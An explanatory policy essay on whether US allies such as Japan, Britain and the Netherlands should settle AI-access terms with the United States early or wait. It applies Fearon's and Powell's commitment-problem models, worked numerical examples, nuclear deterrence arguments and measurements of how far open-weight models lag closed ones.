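# Settling early or waiting: how allies should bargain when an AI power shift is uncertain

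## The choice between settling early and waiting

Close allies of the United States may lose bargaining power in the coming years as the United States pulls ahead of them in AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada rely on American companies for the most capable AI models, and American companies rely on allied firms for parts of the chip supply chain. An ally could try to settle the terms of this exchange now, while it still has something the United States needs, or wait until the direction of the technology is clearer. Nobody knows whether a lasting American lead will come, how large it would be or when it would arrive, and each of these uncertainties affects the choice.

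The *leader* is the state that observers expect to pull ahead, which most of the literature takes to be the United States. A *declining ally* is a friendly state whose power relative to the leader observers expect to fall. The ally may well still grow richer. In one scenario from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the citizens of allied countries become very wealthy while their economies become a small fraction of the size of America's.

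### What the allies supply and what they want

Most writers on the subject use the term "middle powers". Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, suggests the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand for this group. The allies are its members with defence ties to Washington, plus smaller states such as the Netherlands.

The allies' best-known contribution is to chipmaking. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea sell to the American technology industry: lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon, along with optics, wafers, specialised materials and the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Some of these products have only one supplier. The London foreign-policy institute Chatham House notes in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) that the Dutch company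 ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

Allies have other things to trade. Leicht argues that AI mainly multiplies what existing factories, laboratories and armies can do, so an ally with a large industrial base gives the leader more to apply its models to. Ukraine has battlefield video, and Lawfare describes a scheme that lets partners train AI models on the footage without taking possession of it. Allies can also offer diplomatic and military backing against China.

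*Leverage* is anything the leader still needs that the ally can give or withhold. An ally may not have sole control over what it supplies. American export rules, for example, cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so Washington has a say over goods it does not produce. Brookings also advises allies not to use their supply positions to apply pressure at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

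In return, the allies most want frontier access, meaning permission and the practical ability to use the most capable models. *Cut Off* (Leicht, 2026) gives three reasons to expect this access to become scarce. Developers hold back models that could help attackers, there are too few chips to serve every customer, and the US government may ration access for its own ends, as it did briefly in June 2026. Allies also want a share of the economic gains, defences against AI-enabled attack, and some assurance that a much stronger United States would respect their sovereignty.

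Building their own frontier models would spare allies some of this bargaining. In an interview that Reed wrote up for 80,000 Hours, Leicht puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. According to Brookings, five American companies may together make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

### Power shifts and decisive leads

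What a state can demand in a negotiation depends on how it would fare if the talks failed. If the United States and its allies stopped cooperating on AI today, the allies would lose the best models and the United States would lose machines and memory that it cannot quickly replace. If American AI later designs and builds good substitutes for those parts, a breakdown would hurt only the allies, and the United States could offer them worse terms. A *power shift* is a change in what each side could obtain if bargaining broke down.

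Allies need to assess the size of a power shift separately from its speed, which covers both how soon it comes and how abruptly. A very large shift spread over thirty years leaves room for many rounds of renegotiation, and in most of them the ally still has something to offer. If the same shift happens within a single year, there may be one round or none. A small shift is bearable at almost any speed. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Powell (2006) found that bargains between states are in danger of collapsing when shifts are both large and rapid.

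Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a similar division for AI in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. They sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They add that the two may move together, because scaling with huge amounts of computing power could both speed up progress and favour the leading country. The premium is only a rough guide to the size of a power shift. It measures the gap between models, but a better model changes a negotiation only to the extent that its owner can turn it into wealth, weapons or independence from suppliers.

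The far end of the scale is a *decisive lead*, an AI advantage large enough for its holder to get its way against all other states and keep doing so. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the test is whether the holder could forcibly stop every other country's AI programme. Scholars call current international relations anarchic because no authority above states enforces agreements among them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive lead could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy.

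An ally can doubt whether any state will ever hold such a lead. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Segal reports that many people in the leading laboratories think superintelligence, AI better than humans in every field, could arrive within three to five years if performance keeps rising with scale, though he adds that this is not guaranteed. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. This pattern is evidence against a lasting lead, but it may not continue. Leicht attributes part of the followers' success to distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, and developers have strong commercial reasons to stop it. If AI also begins to speed up its own development, Segal thinks the gap could widen until middle powers can never close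 it.

It is also uncertain who would win. At most one side can win such a race, and *Triple Risk* says there is no guarantee that it would be the United States. Forethought expects American companies to reach superintelligence first, but calls the contest with China unclear. The date of the power shift matters even to an ally that is sure of everything else, because if it signs an agreement twenty years too soon, it makes concessions for twenty years longer than it needed to.

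### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose a couple agree that one of them will pay the bills while the other goes through medical school, and that the doctor's salary will later support them both. During training, the student needs the spouse's wages and has good reason to keep the agreement. After qualifying, the doctor has a high income and no longer needs those wages, but the spouse has already paid. So the promise is weak even if the student is sincere, and the spouse can see this when the student makes it.

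This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise fails to persuade because the side making it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Keller, in the *Vermont Law Review*, discusses a marriage that ended this way. Janet and Mark Sullivan separated when Mark had just finished his medical residency. They owned some used furniture and two cars they were still paying for. Janet argued that the medical degree came from both spouses' efforts and sacrifices and was the greatest asset of the marriage.

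Janet Sullivan could make that argument in court, but an ally has no court that could compel a superpower to hand over access to its models. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which made this problem central to the study of conflict, stresses that the distrust does not depend on anyone's bad character. Even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly, the rising state cannot bind itself to leave its future advantage unused. Tokyo could therefore trust the present American government completely and still have reason to worry, since a later government with far greater power would decide whether to keep the promise. Forethought raises the same worry about a deal that exchanges chips for access, because the United States may no longer need allied support once it has superintelligence.

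Fearon's model is deliberately simple and leaves out some of the reasons real allies keep their promises. A leading state may keep an inconvenient promise because its companies have money at stake in the allied country, because other allies are watching, or because its voters would object to a betrayal. A commitment problem therefore makes a promise less likely to hold without making every promise worthless.

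### The two courses and how they go wrong

An *early settlement* is an agreement with the leader, made before the shift, that fixes terms such as access to AI models, a share of the benefits or respect for sovereignty. *Waiting* means putting off binding terms to learn more, while keeping the ability to settle later. A government that has no AI policy is not waiting in this sense, because it lets that ability lapse. Building leverage fits either course. Leicht points out that a country with stronger industry and a firmer place in the supply chain would be better off even if AI fell short of expectations.

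Leicht advises allies to negotiate as early as possible because he expects their terms to worsen as AI grows in importance. High Variance, a podcast on which he appeared, puts the time left to act at perhaps a few years. By contrast, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a comparison of South Korea, Singapore and India, treats delay and hedging as one way such states gain influence over AI governance. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads. If that is right, the United States will have less to withhold from allies that wait.

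An ally that settles early may make concessions for protection against a lead that never comes. According to Chatham House, a country that aligns itself fully with one AI superpower gives up room for manoeuvre, some control over its own standards and regulations, and access to technologies and markets in the rival bloc. Chatham House also cites Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. The purchase looked like a vote of confidence in British AI at the time, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss. This was a private sale, not a government treaty, but it shows how badly people can misprice an asset before they know what the technology will become. The economist Caffarra (2026) goes further in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks the forecasts behind such bargains are fantasy and that Europe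 would be paying American firms to capture it.

An ally that settles early can also predict the leader correctly and still lose if the leader later breaks its promises. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain "both willing and able" to provide access. The bet would fail if the United States backed away from its promises or if China won the race. In either case, the ally would already have made its concessions and would have little left to bargain with for new terms.

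An ally that waits may end up with nothing left to trade, even if its goods are as good as ever. For example, American AI could make a Dutch lithography machine unnecessary even though the machine still works as well as it did before. Leicht doubts that this must happen, because even a country that is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. His argument is persuasive while the United States is stretched by a race with China, but much less so once that race is over. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy recommend keeping options open where the right choice is unclear, but they also warn that countries that wait for total clarity may find it is too late.

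### A theory about enemies, applied to friends

Fearon and Powell developed their models to explain war. In these models, a declining state can lock in its position by attacking a rising rival while it still has a fair chance of winning. Fearon recognized that the state may do this even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Writers on AI have mostly applied these ideas to war too. For example, the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's work to assess the risk of a pre-emptive war.

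For a US ally such as Japan or Canada, "locking in" means striking a bargain while it still has leverage, not going to war. The fear of a worse peace later applies well to allies, but their threats are much milder. They can slow their cooperation or lean towards China, an option that Forethought recommends keeping open while admitting that it is far outside present politics. An early settlement is also less secure than a military victory. In Fearon's model, the winner of a war imposes its preferred terms in every later period, whereas an ally that settles early depends on the leader continuing to keep its promise. The theory therefore gives an ally good reason to worry about decline, but it does not show that an early agreement would solve the problem.

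Whether an ally should settle now depends on four quantities. The first is the probability that the leader gains a decisive lead while the agreement is meant to apply. The second is the loss from settling late, which is the difference between the terms the ally could get today and those it could get after the shift. If the leader would offer the same terms later, this loss is zero and the ally has no reason to hurry. The third is what the ally gives up by settling, in both concessions and choices, whether or not a lead ever comes. The fourth is the probability that the leader still keeps the agreement after the shift. If that probability is close to zero, an early settlement gives almost no protection against a decisive lead, however probable the lead and however large the loss from settling late.

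## The case for settling early when the power shift is certain

The argument for settling early is easiest to follow when both sides know that the leader will pull ahead, by how much, and when. The probability of a decisive lead is then one, and the ally's choice depends on what it loses by settling late, what it gives up by settling, and how likely the leader is to keep its word. Fearon and Powell built their models of war for this kind of situation. In these models, bargaining can fail even though the two states know everything about each other.

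### Fearon's two states

In Fearon's model, two states divide one unit of something valuable, such as territory, in each period, which we can call a year. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of a war imposes its terms in every later year, but both sides lose something by fighting. Because neither side gains from the other's losses, both would always prefer some peaceful division to a war. If the balance of power never changed, they would agree on one.

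Now let the rising state's chance of winning go up from p₁ this year to p₂ next year and stay there. From next year on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. It can promise today to demand less, but nothing holds it to the promise. All it can hand over for certain is this year's benefits. The declining state therefore compares a war now, at better odds, with at most one excellent year followed by a long run of poor ones. It fights if

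δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²

Here k is the declining state's cost of war. The discount factor δ is the weight both states give to next year's benefits relative to this year's, so if δ is 0.9, a benefit one year away counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit today. The states bear the cost of war once, while the benefits continue forever, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as δ approaches one. Very patient states would therefore fight over almost any lasting loss of power.

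Fearon illustrates the problem with the summer of 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared what it would then do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but Fearon thinks the promise would not have been worth proposing. Austria could not have stopped a stronger Russia from pushing harder in the Balkans, so Russia would have been tempted to do so whatever its leaders had intended. He does not claim that this reasoning alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

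Fearon's example of Iraqi oil is closer to the position of an AI customer. He argues that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, the danger to the United States would have been a dominant seller's bargaining power over a country that relied on oil, not an invasion. He adds that one could predict higher prices without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's future intentions. Several American companies now compete for allied customers, which helps keep AI prices down, but one government can restrict all of their exports.

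### What the rising side can credibly promise

Powell generalizes the argument. Two sides share a stream of benefits, and each has some way to "lock in" a share of it for good. A state can fight, for example, and a faction can mount a coup. Any such method wastes part of the benefits, so both sides would do better to agree.

Let V be today's value of the whole stream. At one unit a year, V equals 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Let R₀ be what the rising side can lock in this year, R₁ what it can lock in next year, and F₀ what the declining side can lock in this year. Next year the rising side will never accept less than R₁, because it could take that much by force. Whatever it promises today, then, the declining side can count on no more than V − R₁ from next year onwards. The rising side can add all of this year's benefits, so its best credible offer is worth 1 + δ(V − R₁). If that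 is less than F₀, the declining side locks in its share while it still can. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for a breakdown:

δR₁ − R₀ > V − (R₀ + F₀)

The left-hand side is the shift in power in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus from cooperation, which is the total to be divided minus what the two parties could secure separately. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the surplus.

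The condition becomes much simpler for a war that destroys a share d of the benefits. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by D, and both states are very patient, they fight when

D(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of everything, D must exceed 0.25 for war to occur. Suppose a rising state's chance of winning goes from 40 to 70 per cent. If its rival fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of the 0.8 units that survive each year, or 0.48. After the shift, the rising state could secure 70 per cent of 0.8, or 0.56, leaving the rival at most 0.44, so the rival fights now. If the rising state's chance had risen only to 60 per cent, the rival could have received up to 0.52 a year and would have had no reason to fight.

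One year's benefits hardly matter to states this patient, compared with all the years to come, but they can decide whether less patient states fight. With δ at 0.9, the rival in the first example expects 4.8 units from fighting. The rising state can offer it one unit at once and later benefits worth 3.96 today. The total of 4.96 is slightly more than the rival expects from fighting, so it is enough to keep the peace. Giving benefits before the shift can therefore keep the peace where a promise could not. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later survey of this work, that access to capital markets or help from outsiders can ease the problem, because the rising side then has more to give now. This is encouraging for allies, since American AI companies already raise very large sums against expected future profits.

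Powell admits that his condition needs a very large shift and that this may look suspicious. A state that sees its power slipping can usually offset part of the loss by moving resources from consumption to arms. An ally could similarly invest in the industries the leader depends on. How much this helps depends on whether the leader's AI can find substitutes faster than the ally can build new strengths.

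### Slow decline

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, but Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also lead to preventive war if they persist. An ally therefore can't ignore a gradual decline. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 40 to 70 per cent over six years, by five percentage points a year. Each step is far too small to cause a breakdown by itself, but a very patient rival will consider the whole shift. By fighting at the start it could expect 0.48 a year, whereas if it waited it would get at most 0.44 a year for ever after the six years, even if it received every benefit during them.

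This gives allies less reason to be reassured by having many rounds of renegotiation ahead. Japan might get acceptable terms in each round and still lose most of what it once had over fifteen years. Having many rounds helps Japan only if it uses the early ones to obtain something that lasts.

Krainin also finds that a power shift may lead to war only after some delay. By the same reasoning, an ally that foresees its decline need not settle immediately. If a country knew that its leverage would hold through 2032 and collapse in 2033, it could keep its freedom of action for years and settle in 2032. When the shift is certain, settling early means settling before the leverage is lost, and only an ally that does not know the date has to worry about waiting too long.

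### From enemies to allies

Schweller finds in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, democracies facing a rising state have accommodated it, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. An early settlement with a friendly leader is a form of accommodation.

Powell's survey includes a similar but peaceful case. A political party that expects to lose office for a long time may fix its policy in a form that later governments cannot easily change. The party knows that a policy that could adapt to events would be better, but it accepts a rigid one so that it can choose what the policy will be. An ally that settles early also accepts terms that may fit badly in ten years, in exchange for choosing them while it still has some influence.

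However, the party has institutions that keep its policy in force after it leaves office, while an ally has none that could restrain a much stronger government. By Powell's reasoning, the leader cannot credibly promise better terms than it would be willing to give after the shift anyway. Taken strictly, this means the ally gains nothing from settling early except what the leader hands over immediately.

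A settlement is therefore worth only what the leader will still want, or be obliged, to honour. Fearon's and Powell's models leave out the commercial and reputational reasons a leader may have for keeping an old promise, and any case for relying on an early settlement has to rest on those reasons. Treaties, inspections and other devices can make a promise harder to break, but they too have to constrain a much stronger partner.

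The ally's concessions can make the problem worse. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few very small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought Leningrad could not be defended without them, and the Finnish government refused. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. The Soviet Union and Finland then fought the Winter War, which Fearon thinks both would have preferred to avoid.

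Concessions of this sort can continue without conflict. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory that changes hands makes its new owner slightly stronger. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker one always finds it just worthwhile to agree, so it keeps losing territory without a war. Bargaining breaks down only if a single concession causes a jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

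The Netherlands faces a mild form of this problem with its lithography machines. Selling one more machine to an American customer changes the balance very little, but if ASML moved its engineers and production to the United States, the Dutch government would lose much of its leverage in one step. An ally that wants to settle early should prefer to offer things it can continue to supply or withhold, such as further deliveries, maintenance or diplomatic support.

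### Bargaining over the sources of power

If a leader's promise fails because it will be too strong to need to keep it, the leader could agree to become less strong. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this possibility to the standard model. Two states divide territory, which they value for its own sake, and capabilities such as weapons, which determine who would win a war in the next period. A rising state can hand over or destroy some of its capabilities now. This limits what it can demand later, so the declining state does not have to trust its promise. Chadefaux proves that if states can trade capabilities freely, even a very large and rapid shift in power never leads to war.

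Chadefaux gives several historical cases. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and four other powers limited their fleets when American shipbuilding threatened to overtake the Royal Navy. The agreement meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and their partners placed coal and steel, the basic materials of war, under a common High Authority. It could fine members that broke the rules but could not physically enforce its decisions. Chadefaux argues that this arrangement let Germany's economy grow without causing an uncontrolled shift in power between Germany and France.

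The coal and steel arrangement is the closer parallel for allies, because its members were trying to become partners and did not have to give up their growth. An AI version might place a large part of the leader's computing capacity on allied territory, under joint control. The leader could still use that capacity in ordinary times but would lose more from a quarrel with its allies.

Chadefaux also explains that such bargains can fail because knowledge and experience are hard to give up or transfer. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge produces power mainly in combination with material things. In AI, these include chips and power stations. Bargains can also fail because some capabilities cannot be divided. A country either has a first nuclear weapon or does not, and an AI system that can take over AI research might be similar. In that case the leader could find no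 concession of the right size, since a small one would not reassure the ally and a large one would give away the lead.

The most serious difficulty Chadefaux raises for AI is that the same resource can provide both wealth and power. He suggests that China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours. An American government would have the same objection to limiting AI systems that raise incomes at home. It would also worry about falling behind China, and Chadefaux lists third parties among the things that make these negotiations difficult. Moving computing capacity to Japan or Britain would partly address the worry about China, because China would not gain from the transfer. It would not address the objection about incomes if American voters saw the jobs and tax revenue going abroad.

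Differences in patience can also prevent a deal. Chadefaux shows that a rising state that cares little about the future may refuse to give up enough today to satisfy a declining state that cares about the future a great deal. An American president who wants results before the next election and an ally planning for the next thirty years could therefore fail to agree, even if both accept the same forecast.

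### The choice in numbers

An invented example puts the ally's side of the decision into numbers. They illustrate the reasoning and estimate nothing. Suppose an ally can obtain one of two packages from the leader, both covering frontier access, a share of the economic benefits and protection against AI-enabled attack:

- If the ally settles before the shift, the package is worth G = 100 to it once the decisive lead has come.
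- If it settles afterwards, the leader needs it less, and the package is worth only g = 40.
- Settling costs the ally c = 15 in concessions and lost choices, whenever it settles.
- The leader keeps the agreement with probability h = 0.6. If the leader breaks it, the ally gets nothing and does not recover its costs.

When the lead is certain to come, the ally can expect hG − c from settling now, which is 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45. If it waits and settles later, it can expect hg − c, which is 0.6 × 40 − 15 = 9. Settling now is better by 36.

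The cost of settling drops out of this comparison because it is 15 in either case. That leaves h(G − g), the loss from settling late multiplied by the chance that the agreement survives. The cost would matter if the ally might never need to settle, but that cannot happen when the power shift is certain.

The example treats early and late promises as equally reliable, which may overstate the reliability of the early one. A leader that signs after the shift already knows how strong it is, and no later gain in power will tempt it to break the terms. If the leader always keeps late agreements, waiting is worth 40 − 15 = 25, still less than the 45 from settling early. But settling early is then better only if h is above 0.4, because at 0.4 the early package is worth 40 on average, the same as the guaranteed late package.

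### Trusting a dominant patron

The calculation depends on h, which some writers think is very low. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. The patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rivals. Even then, they argue, the ally has given up its autonomy completely and has no recourse if the patron later violates its sovereignty.

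Assuming a certain American lead removes the first of these risks but not the others. A government that has lost control of its AI systems, or is fighting a major war, will probably not be able to honour an agreement with Canada. The chance h therefore has to reflect both the leader's ability and its willingness to keep its word. An 80 per cent chance that the leader avoids both disasters, combined with a 75 per cent chance that it then keeps its promise, would give the 0.6 in the example. Someone who agrees with Amadori, Behrens and colleagues about the danger would choose much lower numbers.

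| Chance of being honoured (h) | Value of settling now (100h − 15) | Value of settling late (40h − 15) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 45 | 9 |
| 0.375 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | −9 |

At h = 0.15, the ally breaks even on an early deal because it gives up 15 for a package worth 15 on average. A late deal at the same h would leave it 9 worse off, so it should refuse one. If h is below 0.15, an early deal also leaves the ally worse off, even though the leader is certain to pull ahead and later terms are certain to be worse.

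This is a strong objection to relying on promises, but it does not make waiting safe, because an ally that refuses to settle would also have no recourse against a state with a decisive lead. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues do not recommend waiting either. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper from the same group, proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to stop superintelligence from being built, without assuming that the superpowers would cooperate at first. If the agreement worked, the lead would no longer be certain. An ally that thinks the agreement cannot work still has to decide what to ask of the leader.

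Such an ally can ask for terms that the leader delivers before the shift. Forethought suggests that allies build secure data centres at home with frontier AI companies, in return for guaranteed access, and buy large stakes in those companies. Chatham House gives the United Arab Emirates, which it considers "a valued partner, not a vassal state", as an example of a country that bargained from strength. The country gave up hopes of full technological independence and used its capital, energy and location to win access to advanced models and a place in the American data centre network.

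Early delivery makes the deal worth much more to the ally. Suppose that 30 of the 100 units arrive before the shift in a form that the leader cannot take back, while the other 70 still depend on its promise. At h = 0.15, the deal is now worth 30 + 0.15 × 70 − 15 = 25.5, up from zero. At h = 0.6, it is worth 57. The ally would break even with 15 units delivered in advance, even if the leader broke every remaining promise.

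An ally has to be strict about what it counts as delivered. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would stay there, but it loses value quickly if the United States stops supplying new chips and models. Shares in an American company remain subject to American law. Stronger candidates are cyber defences that allied staff can maintain themselves, factories that run without American permission, and engineers who have learned to build and operate advanced systems. Chadefaux counts knowledge among the things a state can hardly give up, and for the same reason a leading state would find it hard to take back what allied engineers had learned. Training engineers and building factories takes years, so an ally that wants these assets before the shift has to start negotiating well ahead of it.

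## Uncertainty about how large the lead will be

A real ally cannot be sure that the leader will gain a decisive lead. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found enough technical uncertainty to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" expectations about security. Stanford FSI describes two possibilities. In one, a handful of laboratories could build a runaway advantage, and American technology might then become central to the world's economy and security. In the other, open models could stay competitive and good enough for most purposes, which would leave many countries with less at stake in the contest to build the most advanced models.

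### Arguments that a lead would be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage that advanced AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear too. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require something like sensors that reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, or a missile shield that lets nothing through. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would matter more than any single weapon, because it would speed up the invention of every later weapon.

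The economic argument is that if AI agents can do skilled work, a country can add to its workforce by running more of them, so a large stock of chips matters more than a large population. Davidson (2025), in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, considers how this could affect countries' shares of world output. Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If AI makes growth accelerate, the economy that is further along grows faster at every date, so its share of world output keeps rising without conquest.

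As growth accelerates, a lead of a few months also becomes a larger gap in output. Suppose a follower reaches every level of output three months after the leader. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, the leader's economy is 1 per cent larger. If output doubles every year, it is 19 per cent larger, and if output doubles every month, it is eight times as large. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, makes a similar point about AI capabilities. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

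AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The country leading in AI could then quickly build the forces needed to strike a rival's nuclear weapons, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures in time.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give the leader a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were extremely rapid and undermined nuclear deterrence. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states could probably keep up by developing their own. They could also interfere if they saw early on where a project was heading.

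Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to the point where each would use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any rival project that came near to dominance. Someone who accepts their whole argument would expect superintelligence to be extremely powerful, but would be less confident that any one state will get to use it alone.

### Nuclear deterrence and physical limits

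Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it "not at all clear" that a decisive lead is possible. They cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that such a lead is unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI. That state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions.

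Fearon gives the nuclear argument in detail in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has an enormous economic and military advantage over North Korea but still cannot safely overthrow its government. Fearon sees no reason why an even larger advantage, gained through AI, would change this.

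To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. A defender can also add decoys, or make some choices by tossing a coin, and no amount of intelligence can predict those choices without the necessary information. A rival could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into a port. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

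Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a related argument in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), which they discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even if a strike destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 per cent could still do vast damage to the United States. Most leaders, according to the summary, would not attempt a first strike without complete certainty, which AI cannot provide.

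A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on that claim about leaders. Let V be what the attacker gains if a first strike succeeds, D the destruction it suffers if the strike fails, I the cost of attacking and π the probability of success. The attacker is indifferent between striking and holding back when

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If attacking takes negligible resources and π is 0.95, a strike is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than one-nineteenth of the destruction. At 0.99, the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth. A leader who reasoned this way would be more tempted to strike as the odds improved, long before success was certain. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are probably right that few leaders would accept a 1 per cent chance of losing several cities, but this is a judgement about people that facts about AI cannot settle.

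Another weakness of the deterrence argument is that countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of America's nuclear deterrent. Construction formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner could modify them.

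Fearon replies that the attacker faces delays too. A brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and trained units, all of which depend on thousands of decisions by people with conflicting preferences. Deterrence is then in danger only if AI shortens the leader's delays much more than the defender's. This could happen if the leader automated its factories first.

### What deterrence leaves open for allies

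Most of this debate is about whether the United States could dominate China or Russia, but a much smaller lead can be enough to deprive an ally of its bargaining power. Canada, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not credibly threaten to use its own in a dispute about access to an AI model. Even between enemies, Winter-Levy said in the interview, deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility" of coercion.

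Once the United States no longer needed an ally's goods, it could offer the ally worse terms without using force. An ally that finds Fearon persuasive should think a strategic monopoly less likely, but it should lower its estimate of its own losses by less. Those losses depend more on whether the ally can find a substitute for American AI, and on whether the United States can find substitutes for what the ally sells.

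How long the lead lasts also matters. Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries might expect any American advantage to be temporary, because they would eventually catch up or gain an advantage elsewhere. An ally that expected the lead to be temporary would have less reason to settle early than one facing a permanent loss of the same size, because it could put up with bad terms for a few years and then bargain again.

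### How far behind the followers are

The easiest substitute to measure is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the numerical values that make it work so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In Raschka's figures, the lag for several earlier flagship releases ranged from about two to six months and did not steadily widen or narrow.

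Open models lag further behind closed ones in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's own measurements of the lag, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks, and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks.

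| Measurement | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General capabilities, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| General capabilities, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 of June 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| General capabilities, December 2026 (Raschka) | about 3 months |

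These figures give a rough idea of what an ally would lose today if the United States cut off its access. With enough chips of its own, the ally could still run a model about as good as the best one on public sale in early September. The difference would matter little for translating documents or writing ordinary software, so an American threat to withhold access is weak for such uses. An ally that expects the gap to stay this small has little reason to make large concessions.

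However, the ally would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. If it trusted only American open models, it would be about six months behind. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the ally could be further behind the best AI inside an American company than it appears from the public figures.

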